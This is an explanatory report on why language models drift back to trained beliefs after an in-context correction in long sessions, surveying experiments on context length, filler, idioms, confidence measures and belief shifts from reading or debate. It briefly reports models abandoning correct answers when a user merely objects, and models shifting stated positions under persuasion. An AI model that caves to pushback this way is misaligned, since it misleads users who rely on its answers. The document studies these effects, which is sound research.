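# Why language models return to trained beliefs after a correction in a long context

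## What it means for a correction to hold or to decay

Much of what a language model answers comes from its training, which ended on some date and contained mistakes. People usually correct a mistake by adding the right answer to the text the model reads. This often works, but sometimes the model follows the correction for a while and then, as the conversation grows, returns to the old answer even though the correction is still in the text. This is called a reversion. Reversion is far from universal. Some strong models of 2026 hold a correction across more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a long text can also move a model further from its training.

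For years, programmers using the Python library pandas applied a function to every cell of a table with a method called `applymap`. In version 2.1.0, the pandas developers renamed it `map` and deprecated the old name, which still worked but was due to be removed. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* (2026), the old name has since been removed, so a program that calls `applymap` on a table now stops with an error. Suppose that a model learned pandas from code older than the change, and a programmer tells it at the start of a session that the method is now `map`. The model writes `map` throughout the first few files, but after two hundred more pages of code, error messages and chat, it writes `applymap`.

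The old name is the model's trained belief, or prior, which is the answer it learned in training and gives when nothing in the context is relevant to the question. The programmer's sentence is the correction.

### Weights, context and attention

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that together determine which token it predicts next. It changes them a little at a time, over a vast amount of text, until the predictions are good, and then the weights stay fixed. They contain nothing like a line in a reference book that a user could strike out and replace.

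The context is everything the model reads before it produces the next word: instructions, conversation, documents and its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, a tutorial for lay readers, puts the limit for the company's flagship models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

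Attention brings information from the context into a prediction. The model computes each token's state, a list of numbers, in a series of layers. In each layer, the current position produces a query, which the model scores against the key of every earlier position. The model converts the scores into shares that add up to one and blends the information at the earlier positions in those proportions. When the model is about to name the pandas method, a large share for the programmer's sentence pushes the prediction toward `map`. The weights shape the queries and keys, but in the same computation they also push the prediction directly toward whatever usually followed similar code in training, which favours `applymap`.

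Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, points out that a model computes a token's state when it reads the token, and later text does not change that state. A correction therefore affects only what the model computes afterward, and the states of the sentence it corrects remain available to all later tokens.

A standard model keeps nothing between answers. OpenAI describes each request for text as independent and stateless, so a program continues a conversation by sending the earlier turns again as input. Anthropic likewise has developers send the full history every time. Both companies also offer to store the history for the developer, but the model still reads it, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as new input. Providers may save the states of text they have already processed to avoid repeating the computation. Those states depend only on the weights and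 the text, so saving them gives the model no memory beyond the text.

A correction in the context never overwrites a trained belief. The programmer's sentence doesn't change the weights, so in a new session without that sentence, the model writes `applymap` again. Overwriting the belief requires changing the weights, either through further training or through model editing, which is more targeted. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) applies model editing to outdated function names like `applymap`.

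"Decay" is a risky word for what happens in the long session, since it suggests a memory that wears out with time. If the programmer left for a month and came back, the model would have the same chance of writing `map` as before, given the same weights and the same text. The balance between correction and trained belief shifts because of the text added to the context, and it need not shift gradually. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of 57 long coding sessions, found that models could drift from their usual assistant manner by the earliest point measured and then stay there, without drifting steadily further as the session lengthened. That result concerns manner and not facts, but it is a good reason not to infer a gradual decline from one late failure. Added text can also move a model away from its trained beliefs. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs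 of Language Models*, report a 27.2% shift in the political positions that Grok 4 stated after it had read texts from the opposing side.

### What "belief" means for a language model

This report uses "belief" in a thin sense, to mean a stable pattern in a language model's answers and actions. Philosophers have a version of this idea called the dispositional account, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces to Stalnaker and Marcus. On that account, believing something means having a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that fits language models more closely. Under this criterion, a model believes a proposition if it consistently outputs that proposition, or text in line with it, when asked directly. Geng and colleagues also look at actions, such as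 which tool a model picks for a task, and the two measures can give different results. For example, a model might answer `map` when asked directly but still write `applymap` in the file.

Researchers can test whether a model has patterns stable enough to be called beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They gave a model 16 prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, would predict the rest. For highly capable models, this number ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. It did much worse for weaker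 models. The word "belief" is therefore better justified for strong models than for small ones, which is slightly inconvenient because small models are the easiest for researchers to examine internally and experiment on.

Smolin and Wilder also distinguish the model, which is the weights, from an instance, which is the weights plus a particular context. They had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. Differences in the preceding reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a given case. In the pandas session, the trained belief belongs to the weights and the corrected answer belongs to the instance. In the notation of *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), P(a | q) is the probability of answer a to question q from the weights alone, and P(a | q, c) is the probability once the model also reads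 context c.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a serious reason to doubt this account. It argues that model beliefs are unstable and depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. This objection applies more strongly to the corrected answer than to the trained one. When the model writes `map` after the programmer's sentence, that one right answer doesn't show whether the model has a new stable pattern covering the whole session or is complying with the most recent request.

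### Log odds, with a small calculation

Log odds are the handiest scale for the balance between two answers. Divide the probability of `map` by the probability of `applymap` and take the natural logarithm. Zero means even, a positive number favours `map`, and a negative number favours `applymap`. The attraction of the scale is that separate influences can simply add up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the effect of a context in this way. For the renamed function their sum becomes:

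log odds of `map` = trained term + context term

The trained term is constant because the weights do not change. A log odds value L corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Suppose that without a correction the model writes `map` 5% of the time and `applymap` 95%. The trained term is then ln(0.05 / 0.95), or about −2.9. If the correction adds +5 at the start of the session, the sum is +2.1 and the model writes `map` with a probability of 89%. If many pages later the trained term is still −2.9 but the same correction adds only +2, the sum is −0.9 and the probability of `map` falls to 28%.

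Probability changes quickly with log odds near zero and slowly at both extremes. A drop in log odds from +5 to +4 lowers the probability of the corrected answer from 99.3% to 98.2%, which few tests would detect. A drop of the same size from +0.5 to −0.5 lowers it from 62% to 38%. A correction can therefore lose influence for a long time while nearly every answer stays right, and then appear to fail suddenly.

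Bigelow and colleagues observed the corresponding pattern in the opposite direction. They gave models up to 128 examples of a new behaviour. The answers changed slowly at first, then rapidly around the point where the old and new behaviours were equally likely, and then levelled off. Their formula predicted held-out results closely, with a correlation of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B. But they tested mostly yes-or-no questions about personality, with many examples all favouring the same behaviour. A one-line correction followed by a large amount of unrelated code is a different case, and there the sum is better treated as a way to tally competing influences than as an established law.

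### Four failures that look alike

To the programmer there is only one event: `applymap` is back. Four different faults can produce it.

| Failure | What happens | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| The correction loses influence | Added text shrinks what the correction contributes, although its words are still in the context. | The model writes `map` in a short session and `applymap` in a longer one that differs only in irrelevant text. |
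| The trained belief is too strong | The trained term outweighs the correction even at its freshest. | The model writes `applymap` with the correction directly before the request. |
| An older statement competes | Other text in the context, such as old code, pulls toward the old answer. | The model writes `map` again once someone deletes the older text. |
| The correction has dropped out | The software around the model has cut the correction or summarised it away. | A search of the text actually sent to the model does not find it. |

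Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, isolated the loss of influence. They kept only questions that a model always answered the same way, supplied a passage with a different answer, and then varied only the amount of irrelevant text around it. The models gave their trained answers more often as the context grew. The experiment establishes that this failure occurs, but it tested only two small and now old models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't show how common the failure is in current systems.

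A trained belief can also override a correction in a short prompt. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with short prompts about 270 real changes to Python libraries, all made after the models were trained. When the prompt held only a brief description of the change, about a quarter of the outputs made no use of it. Full documentation reduced that to about 7%. In one of the remaining cases, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for a new function, `numpy.unique_values`, in its prompt, but it called the older `numpy.unique` and used the new name for a variable. Not every failure was a return to the old function, though. Of the 195 that remained with the most helpful prompts, 16% used only the old function and 12% mixed old and new, while many of the others left the change out or invented a function that does not exist. These models are also older, and the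 prompts were short, so the study provides evidence about the strength of trained beliefs but little about long sessions.

Older text can compete with a correction even when the model has no trained belief about the fact. Ding gave nine models pairs of sentences such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Training gives a model no reason to prefer Thursday for this meeting. Yet in eight of the nine models, later predictions shifted toward the withdrawn value by 0.6 to 2.3 in log odds, relative to a control in which the same day belonged to a different event. A shift of 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten and would turn the +2.1 in the calculation above into −0.2. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes the same behaviour with stored documents, where a model often repeats an outdated fact even though the correction is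 in the same context.

Current coding agents also struggle when their environment changes. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), all 17 systems scored zero on tasks in which a tool or its calling format changed partway through and made earlier calls invalid. The benchmark does not test trained beliefs, and we cannot tell from its scores alone whether the agents failed because earlier text in the context influenced them or for another reason, such as not looking up the new format.

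A dropped correction is easy to overlook because the programmer can often still see it on the screen. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* notes that chat interfaces can remove the oldest messages first, so a correction made at the start of a session is among the first to be lost. Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary, can lose it too. Memory products that carry notes from one session to the next can also miss a correction. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested two of them, mem0 and LangMem, on a story in which a user named Alice became an administrator and lost the role the same day. Both stored the promotion as a plain fact unless the reversal appeared in the same session.

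A common classification, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) takes from Xu and colleagues, sorts such cases by whether the context contradicts training, one passage contradicts another, or training contradicts itself. It adequately identifies a competing older statement, but it groups a weakened correction with an overpowering trained belief, and those two call for different treatment. When a correction has dropped out of the context, there is no conflict, because the model's answer is then correct given everything available to it.

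The faults also occur together. A session long enough to weaken a correction usually contains a lot of old code as well, and may be close to the point where compaction starts. One reversion can also make the next more likely, because once the model has written `applymap` again, the context contains another use of the old name.

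## Measuring whether the trained answer returns

The programmer can't tell what went wrong from a single late `applymap`. Any of the four faults could have produced it, or the model may be making more mistakes of every kind because the session is long. To distinguish these causes, the programmer would need to test the same request many times, changing one thing at a time.

### The procedure and its controls

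The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question in several wordings with no correction in the context, and keep only the questions that the model answers the same way every time. For pandas, these are the programming tasks on which the model reliably writes `applymap`.
2. Add a passage that gives a different answer, and ask again.
3. Add filler in steps, without touching the passage or the question. Filler is text irrelevant to the question, such as unrelated essays.
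4. At each length, count the trained answers, the corrected answers and all other answers separately.

If the model gives the trained answer more often as the filler grows, the correction is having less effect. Tests of whether a model keeps following an instruction over many turns measure something else, because an instruction doesn't have to contradict a trained belief.

The wording of the contrary passage strongly affects how often a model keeps its trained answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two earlier experiments. In one, which swapped a name inside an existing passage, models kept their trained answers 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages supporting the new answer, models followed the context 96% of the time. A clumsy passage will therefore make a model seem more resistant to correction than it is. Someone testing the pandas correction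 should use the sentence the programmer would actually write, and perhaps also a longer version with documentation, since Ashik and colleagues got very different failure rates from the two.

Three controls are needed to interpret the result. The first is a passage of the same kind that agrees with training. Models get worse at many tasks as the context grows, so a falling score with contrary passages could be part of a general decline. If the score falls just as far with agreeing passages, the contradiction isn't the cause. This comparison is imperfect because, with an agreeing passage, the model can answer correctly from its weights even if it can no longer use the passage at all.

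The test therefore also needs a direct question about the passage, such as "What does the note at the top say the method is now called?" A right answer shows that the model can find the correction, but not that it will act on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) measured both acknowledgment and revision in conversations where a user corrected an earlier request. On coding tasks, models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases and revised their work in 86.4%. On writing tasks, they acknowledged it in 84.0% and revised their work in 94.3%, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

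The remaining control is a short context, with the correction directly before the request and no filler. If the model still writes `applymap`, the correction was ineffective from the start, so failures in longer contexts are not evidence that its effect weakens over the context.

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses a similar set of matched conditions: no evidence, the evidence alone, the evidence inside a long context, and evidence fetched by a search system. Comparing the first three shows what share of the evidence's benefit remains in a long context. Suppose a model writes `map` on 5% of tasks with no correction, 95% with the correction alone and 77% with the correction in a long session. The correction raised the rate by 90 points on its own and by 72 points in the long session, so 80% of its benefit remained.

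Counting trained answers separately from other errors can change a study's conclusion. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, and asked nine models questions about both versions. All nine did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers were ones that would have been right for the original article. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 325 of these questions wrong and gave the original answer in 2.0% of them, so counting every error as a return to training would have overstated the problem about fiftyfold.

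Those percentages probably understate how often a model would return to its trained answer after a real correction. An article about an invented person contains little that would prompt the model to recall the real one, whereas a pandas task still mentions pandas. Tighidet and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced only some of the details. Articles that mixed familiar and altered details were apparently harder for models than fully fictitious ones. Accuracy fell as the replaced share approached half, then partly recovered as the articles became fully fictitious.

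### Two small models and a growing pile of text

Fu and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test, I-WhoQA. They built it from WhoQA, a collection that pairs each name with several passages and answers. They asked the model they were testing every question about each name, and kept only the names for which it always gave the same answer. Because models differ in what they know, the two models tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each got a separate set of 300 examples.

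For one of the names, Wang Nan, Mistral-7B answered "table tennis player" to five differently worded questions about occupation. The passage that agrees with this answer describes a table tennis player born in 1978, while the contrary passage describes a speed skater born in 1987 who competed at the 2010 Winter Olympics. The model read one of the two passages among varying amounts of irrelevant text and gave a short answer. Fu and colleagues counted only answers that matched one of the two sources.

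Both models did worse with passages that contradicted their trained answers than with passages that agreed with them. The gap widened as the context grew and reached 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also gave their trained answers more often as the context grew, and this trend was clearer for Llama, which accepts longer contexts.

The experiment includes the agreeing passage and the short-context case, but no direct question about the passage. Without one, a model that can no longer find the speed skater looks the same as a model that finds the speed skater but still gives the trained answer, table tennis. The added text has weakened the correction in both cases, but better searching would help only in the first. A separate test makes a search problem less likely, since both models scored above 98 out of 100 at finding a sentence hidden in irrelevant essays, though that task was easier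 and involved no contrary trained belief.

The Wang Nan example also shows that a contrary passage is not quite a correction. Two people share the name, and the passage about the skater is consistent with the other one playing table tennis. A model that answers "table tennis player" may be describing the more famous person. A programmer's statement that `applymap` is now `map` is less ambiguous.

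Fu and colleagues then tried to make the models better at using the context with a method called STRING. Models track the distance between tokens, but training gives them little practice with very large distances, so STRING replaces those with smaller ones that training covered well. The models did better on questions whose answers were in the supplied passages, but worse on questions they could answer from training but not from the passages. Even when the text was entirely irrelevant, models using STRING tended to extract an answer from it. A change that helps a model keep using a correction can therefore also make it use text that it should ignore.

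*Information Abundance Paradox* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in training. Fine-tuning with more relevant context made models better at using helpful context but less robust when the context was missing or misleading. This gives some reason to expect newer models, which are trained on longer texts, to behave differently from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Model size alone may not make much difference. Fu and colleagues also built a test that requires both trained knowledge and the context, by asking for the favourite thing of whoever wrote a named book. The model has to recall from training who wrote the book, then find a sentence about that person in the context. With three distracting sentences of the same form, Llama-3.1-70B scored about 75, no better than the 8B version, while Qwen2.5-72B scored about 99.

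### Spilled beans at 128,000 tokens

The most careful recent test, *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026), uses idioms. The model reads a document that opens with either a warehouse storing sacks of kidney beans, black beans and lentils, or a team guarding confidential plans for a product launch. Filler text follows, and then the sentence "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans." The model must choose whether Riley revealed a secret or spilled actual beans.

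The trained belief here is a preferred reading of a phrase, which is milder than a belief about a fact, and the scene hints at the right reading without stating it. Otherwise the design follows the procedure closely. For each case the model answers three separate prompts: the question about Riley, a direct question about which scene the document described, and the question about Riley with an uninformative note in place of the scene. The model's answer to the third prompt is its trained answer. He and colleagues repeated this prompt at every length, which was useful because the trained answer also changed slightly. At 128K it matched the answer given without filler in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

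The test used 25 English expressions, each with a literal and a figurative scene, and seven amounts of filler from zero to 128K tokens (1K = 1,024), for 350 combinations per model. Two annotators who had not seen the models' answers chose the intended reading for each of the 50 scenes. The eight models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-35B, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M3, and Google's Gemma-4-26B. The prompts included an instruction to use the whole document.

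He and colleagues report an override rate for each model. This is the share of cases with a contrary trained belief in which the model follows the context:

override rate = conflict cases answered according to the context / all conflict cases

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest override rate. Without the scene, it answered 175 of the 350 combinations wrongly, and these are its conflict cases. With the scene, it switched to the right answer in 141 of them, an override rate of 0.806, and kept its default answer in the other 34 (19.4%).

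Two controls rule out simpler explanations for those 34 failures. In 33 of them, the model identified the scene correctly when asked directly, so trouble finding the scene could explain at most one. The other 175 combinations are the agreeing-passage control, where the trained answer already fitted the scene. DeepSeek V4 Pro got only four of these wrong, or 2.3%. If the long document had merely confused the model, it would have failed at similar rates in both groups.

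Across the eight models, override rates ranged from 0.806 to 1.000, while accuracy on the direct question was between 0.989 and 1.000 for the same conflict cases. GLM-4.7, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus did not fail at any length.

The three models with perfect scores were also the only three that He and colleagues left on their providers' default settings. For the other five, they switched off extended thinking, the reasoning a model can write before it answers. The difference in scores may come from the settings as much as from the models, and He and colleagues list the effect of extended reasoning as an open question. The perfect scores also did not carry over to a second set of 30 expressions, where GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 had override rates of about 0.88. However, nobody had checked the intended answers in that set by hand, so some of the apparent failures may be due to faulty questions.

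When the two questions are in separate prompts, a model might find the scene when asked about it but miss it when asked about Riley, so good performance on the direct question would prove little. He and colleagues therefore put both questions into one prompt for three models, at 64K and 128K and in both orders. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified all 50 scenes in each of the four combinations but still misread the expression four or five times in each. So DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least, sometimes finds the scene and fails to use it. MiniMax-M3 showed a smaller gap between finding the scene and using it, and GLM-5.1 showed none. This control can't give an override rate, because establishing the trained answer requires a prompt without the scene.

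Five of the 25 expressions account for 61 of the 104 misreadings across all models, and all 61 occurred when the scene called for the literal meaning. "Cold feet" alone produced 19. In all 19, the model had identified the literal scene correctly but still chose the figurative reading that it gave with no scene. An average override rate for a mixed set of questions can therefore be a poor guide to any particular correction, so the rate for `applymap` has to be measured with tests on `applymap`.

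### Whether the rate falls with length

An override rate pooled over all lengths cannot show decay. A model that fails on 20% of cases at every length gets the same pooled rate as one that starts with no failures and ends with 40%, provided the lengths have equal numbers of cases. In the first model, the correction is weak from the beginning and stays equally weak. Only the second has anything that deserves to be called decay. The separate rates from He and colleagues are more informative. The table leaves out the three models that never failed:

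| Model | No filler | 512 | 2K | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.769 | 0.783 | 0.680 | 0.760 | 0.792 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.885 | 0.840 | 0.962 | 0.769 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.962 | 0.880 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.923 | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
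| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.917 | 0.880 | 0.960 | 0.870 | 0.935 |

Most of the increase in DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on conflict cases happens within the first 2,000 or so tokens of filler. Without filler it made no mistakes, so the scene was strong enough to override the trained reading. It failed on 4 of 26 cases with 512 tokens of filler and 6 of 26 with 2K. Beyond that the failures show no trend, with 5 of 23 at 8K, 8 of 25 at 32K, 6 of 25 at 64K and 5 of 24 at 128K.

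Gemma-4-26B's pattern looks more like decay, with nine of its 13 failures at the two greatest lengths. He et al. repeated its runs at 64K and 128K three times and got identical answers, so random variation in the service does not explain the failures. But each rate in the table is based on roughly 25 cases. If the true rate is 0.8, a sample of 25 has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, and the cases are not fully independent because they share expressions. Most of the variation in the table is within that margin. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 250 conflict cases at each length, so a small test of one's own would give only a rough estimate.

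In some runs with longer contexts, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the right reading in 86% of all cases at about half a million tokens and in 88% at about a million. It answered every direct question about the scene correctly at both lengths. The setup differed from the main test, so these figures can't be read as a continuation of the table, but they show no further decline between the two lengths.

He and colleagues come closest to counting reversions when they follow individual cases. They took the cases that a model read correctly without filler and whose scene it still identified at 128K, then checked whether it still chose the right reading at that length. MiniMax-M3 failed to do so in 6 of 47 cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5 of 48. GLM-4.7, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Plus chose the right reading in all 50. Because each case was tested in separate prompts of different lengths, nobody observed a model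 accept a correction and then abandon it later in the same conversation, as the programmer did.

### Separating length from distance

Filler between a correction and a request lengthens the context and also puts the correction farther from the request. Neither the main test by He and colleagues nor the basic procedure can separate the effects of length and distance. The distinction matters to the programmer because repeating the correction just before a request removes the distance, but the context is still long.

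Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the effects of length and distance using ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They put the filler first and the needed information directly before the question, so the distance between information and question stayed constant as the length grew. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17% for Mistral-7B. In another version, they left the filler between the information and the question but prevented the model from attending to it, and accuracy dropped by at least 7.9 points. Stronger models of the time, such as GPT-4o, usually lost less accuracy.

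A reply from November 2026, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion that length alone is harmful. It reports that blank space is itself harmful as filler, while neutral prose does no harm when the task is to find information in the context. It attributes most of the loss to passages that compete with the right one. The reply reproduces the drop with hidden filler but reports that the result does not hold in a control with visible filler. The papers disagree partly because Du and colleagues had models solve problems, while the reply concentrates on finding passages. Neither paper tested corrections to trained beliefs. Still, the exchange gives a good reason to use ordinary prose rather than blank space as filler.

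The opposite design holds the total length constant and varies the distance between the evidence and the question. *BioMem* (2026) does this by rearranging irrelevant sessions in a long conversation history. One memory system, A-MEM, scored above 81% at distances up to 26,000 tokens and 76.7% at the greatest distance tested, up to 42,000 tokens. The drop is small, but A-MEM looks up relevant notes before the model answers, so the result is weak evidence about a model that has to read the entire history.

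He and colleagues also varied the scene's position in a pilot with Qwen3.6-35B. At 32K, the override rate was 0.90 with the scene at the start, and 0.70 both in the middle and near the end. Moving the scene later didn't help, but with only 20 cases per position, this is very weak evidence against repeating a correction. The pilot does show that the correction's position is worth recording in tests. Dilution, the decline in a fixed passage's share of attention as the context grows, would affect a correction at any position.

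The content of the filler also needs checking. When He and colleagues planted 16 cues that favoured the wrong reading, DeepSeek V4 Flash did about 10 points worse at interpreting the expression, but its ability to identify the scene barely changed. Its trained answer moved about 38 points towards the cues. Using real pandas code as filler would cause the same problem, because old files full of `applymap` compete with the correction. The test would be realistic, but it would mix the effects of a fading correction and competing text.

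### Why confidence is a poor substitute for answers

A model's answers can stay right while a correction weakens. Its confidence might give an earlier warning, but different ways of measuring confidence give different results.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four measures on the same conversations. The first is the confidence the model states when asked. The second is the likelihood of its answer, calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The third is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal state, which Tran fitted to predict whether the model's first answer was right and did not adjust afterward. The fourth is the probability the model assigns to "true" when judging whether its own answer is true.

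The main experiment used 200 trivia questions and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. After the first answer, the user sent one of several follow-up messages. The table gives the average change in each measure, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the user does | Stated confidence | Answer likelihood | Probe | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
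| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Only the last row resembles a correction. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 84.5%, so the corrections worked. A tester who looked only at stated confidence would have concluded that the model had become less sure, and one who looked only at the probability of "true" would have seen no change.

In this model, the probe followed whichever answer the model had settled on, right or wrong, even though it seems to bypass what the model writes. A rise in the probe therefore doesn't show that a correction took hold. It rose by 0.64 on questions where the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but also by 0.27 on the 16 questions where the model stayed wrong despite the correction. Tran repeated the analysis on questions that the probe had not seen and found the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not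 for four other models. The broader finding is that the measures disagree, while the exact pattern in the table comes from one small model.

Probe readings are also harder to interpret in long conversations. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes internal representations that shifted during a conversation and moved partly back after the model reviewed and criticised its own earlier replies. A probe fitted at the start may therefore measure something different a hundred pages later. If its reading falls, that could mean that the correction has weakened or only that the model's role has changed.

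Testers can still measure the log odds between two fixed answers. For pandas, they can compare the probabilities of `map` and `applymap` at the same point in the same line of code, at every context length. Tran's likelihood measure instead scores whatever answer the model gives, so it changes when the answer changes and can rise simply because the model is repeating itself. Measuring log odds requires access to the model's probabilities, and testers still have to check the result against the answers the model gives.

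In Tran's experiments, when the user objected without offering an answer, the model fixed only 12 wrong answers and abandoned 71 right ones. For 81 questions that it had got wrong twice, asking again up to the fifth turn fixed two, and a fresh chat fixed none. Messages containing the right answer fixed 75% to 95%. The experiments used short trivia questions and small models, but they suggest that the contrary passage in a test should name the new answer. A model's failure to follow "Don't use `applymap`" is weak evidence that it would also fail to follow "use `map`, not `applymap`".

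The second wording is harder to score because a correct reply may also contain the old name. Tran's automatic scoring credited answers such as "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" to the artist the model had rejected. A search for `applymap` would likewise count a comment warning against the old method as a reversion. Checking which method the code calls avoids that mistake.

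## When a long context moves a model away from its training

Not every long context pulls a model back to its training. The main evidence for this comes from Geng and colleagues. In their experiments, models moved away from their first answers after reading or discussing a large amount of text about a question. In the tests with irrelevant filler, by contrast, models that changed their answers mostly moved toward the trained ones.

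### Talking and reading

Geng and colleagues asked a model a question with nothing else in the context, gave it a task that filled the context, and then asked the question again.

In the talking conditions, two models from different companies discussed a question for up to ten rounds. In a debate, each model argued for its own side. In a persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's answer using an assigned technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 requests that raised safety concerns and 30 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model has to say whether a city should let artists perform in a public square when they have a general permit but lack the separate permits for loudspeakers and projections.

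After ten rounds of debate, OpenAI's GPT-5 had changed its answer to 54.7% of the questions. It changed 72.7% when the other model was told to argue with facts and data. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its answers in debates. These percentages are weak evidence of how readily the models change their answers in general, because Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the models disagreed. If two strong models disagree about a question, the trained answer may not be very firm in either.

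In the main reading condition, a model read and summarised up to 80,000 words of political writing. The texts covered 14 topics, half conservative and half progressive, and included *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. Nobody asked the model to take a position on what it read. The model then answered 51 survey questions on subjects like gun control and abortion. Grok 4, from xAI, moved the most, with a 27.2% shift after reading opposing texts. The other five models changed between 6.7% and 18.4% of their answers. Changes were smaller when the models researched the same topics on the web, perhaps because the research software kept short excerpts instead of whole works.

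AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, says that the shifts follow the politics of the text. It mistakenly calls the texts training data, though the models only read them in context. On average, answers did move in the direction of the text, but the net movement was much smaller than the percentages of answers that changed. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers after reading. Its share of conservative answers rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. Some answers must therefore have moved against the text, and part of the 13.5% may be variation from one run to the next.

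Earlier conversation can change a model's answer for the better. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to a user's last message with and without the preceding conversation. An estimated 44.7% of the answers differed materially, and those given with the whole conversation scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%.

### Whether actions followed statements

Geng and colleagues measured actions by asking a model, after some tasks, how it would act in a situation and, after others, by giving it simulated tools. In one simulation, the model works at a border checkpoint and can list applications, inspect them, and approve or deny entry. One applicant is a French business traveller with no documents on file. The model denied the traveller entry, and a second model classified the denial as support for stricter immigration controls.

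This is a noisy measure, since a clerk with no opinion on immigration might also turn away a traveller without documents. Still, the models faced the same kind of choice before and after the added text, so a change in their choices is informative.

| Model and task | Stated answers changed | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
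| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Actions changed in every condition, sometimes more than statements did. Even where the two percentages are close, a model may have changed its statements on some questions and its actions on others. In the persuasion tasks, most of the change in stated answers came in the early rounds, while actions kept changing later.

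### Irrelevant text and relevant text

In their filler tests, Fu and colleagues and He and colleagues added irrelevant text while keeping the case for the new answer the same size. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, the added text was about the disputed question or about politics more broadly, so the case for a different answer could grow with the context. In terms of log odds, opposing text can add to the context term, which filler can shrink.

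The outcome of the programmer's session could depend on what follows the correction. Two hundred pages of unrelated chat would resemble the filler tests. The same amount of new code that calls `map` would be closer to the reading condition, and the model might end up more likely to write `map` than it was at the start.

This suggests that the content of the added text may matter more than its length. If so, two texts of equal length that favour different answers should push a model in opposite directions.

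Geng and colleagues varied the length of the reading. With conservative works, the shift generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens, while with progressive works it usually appeared early or not at all. But they didn't test irrelevant text of the same length, so their main results can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of a long context.

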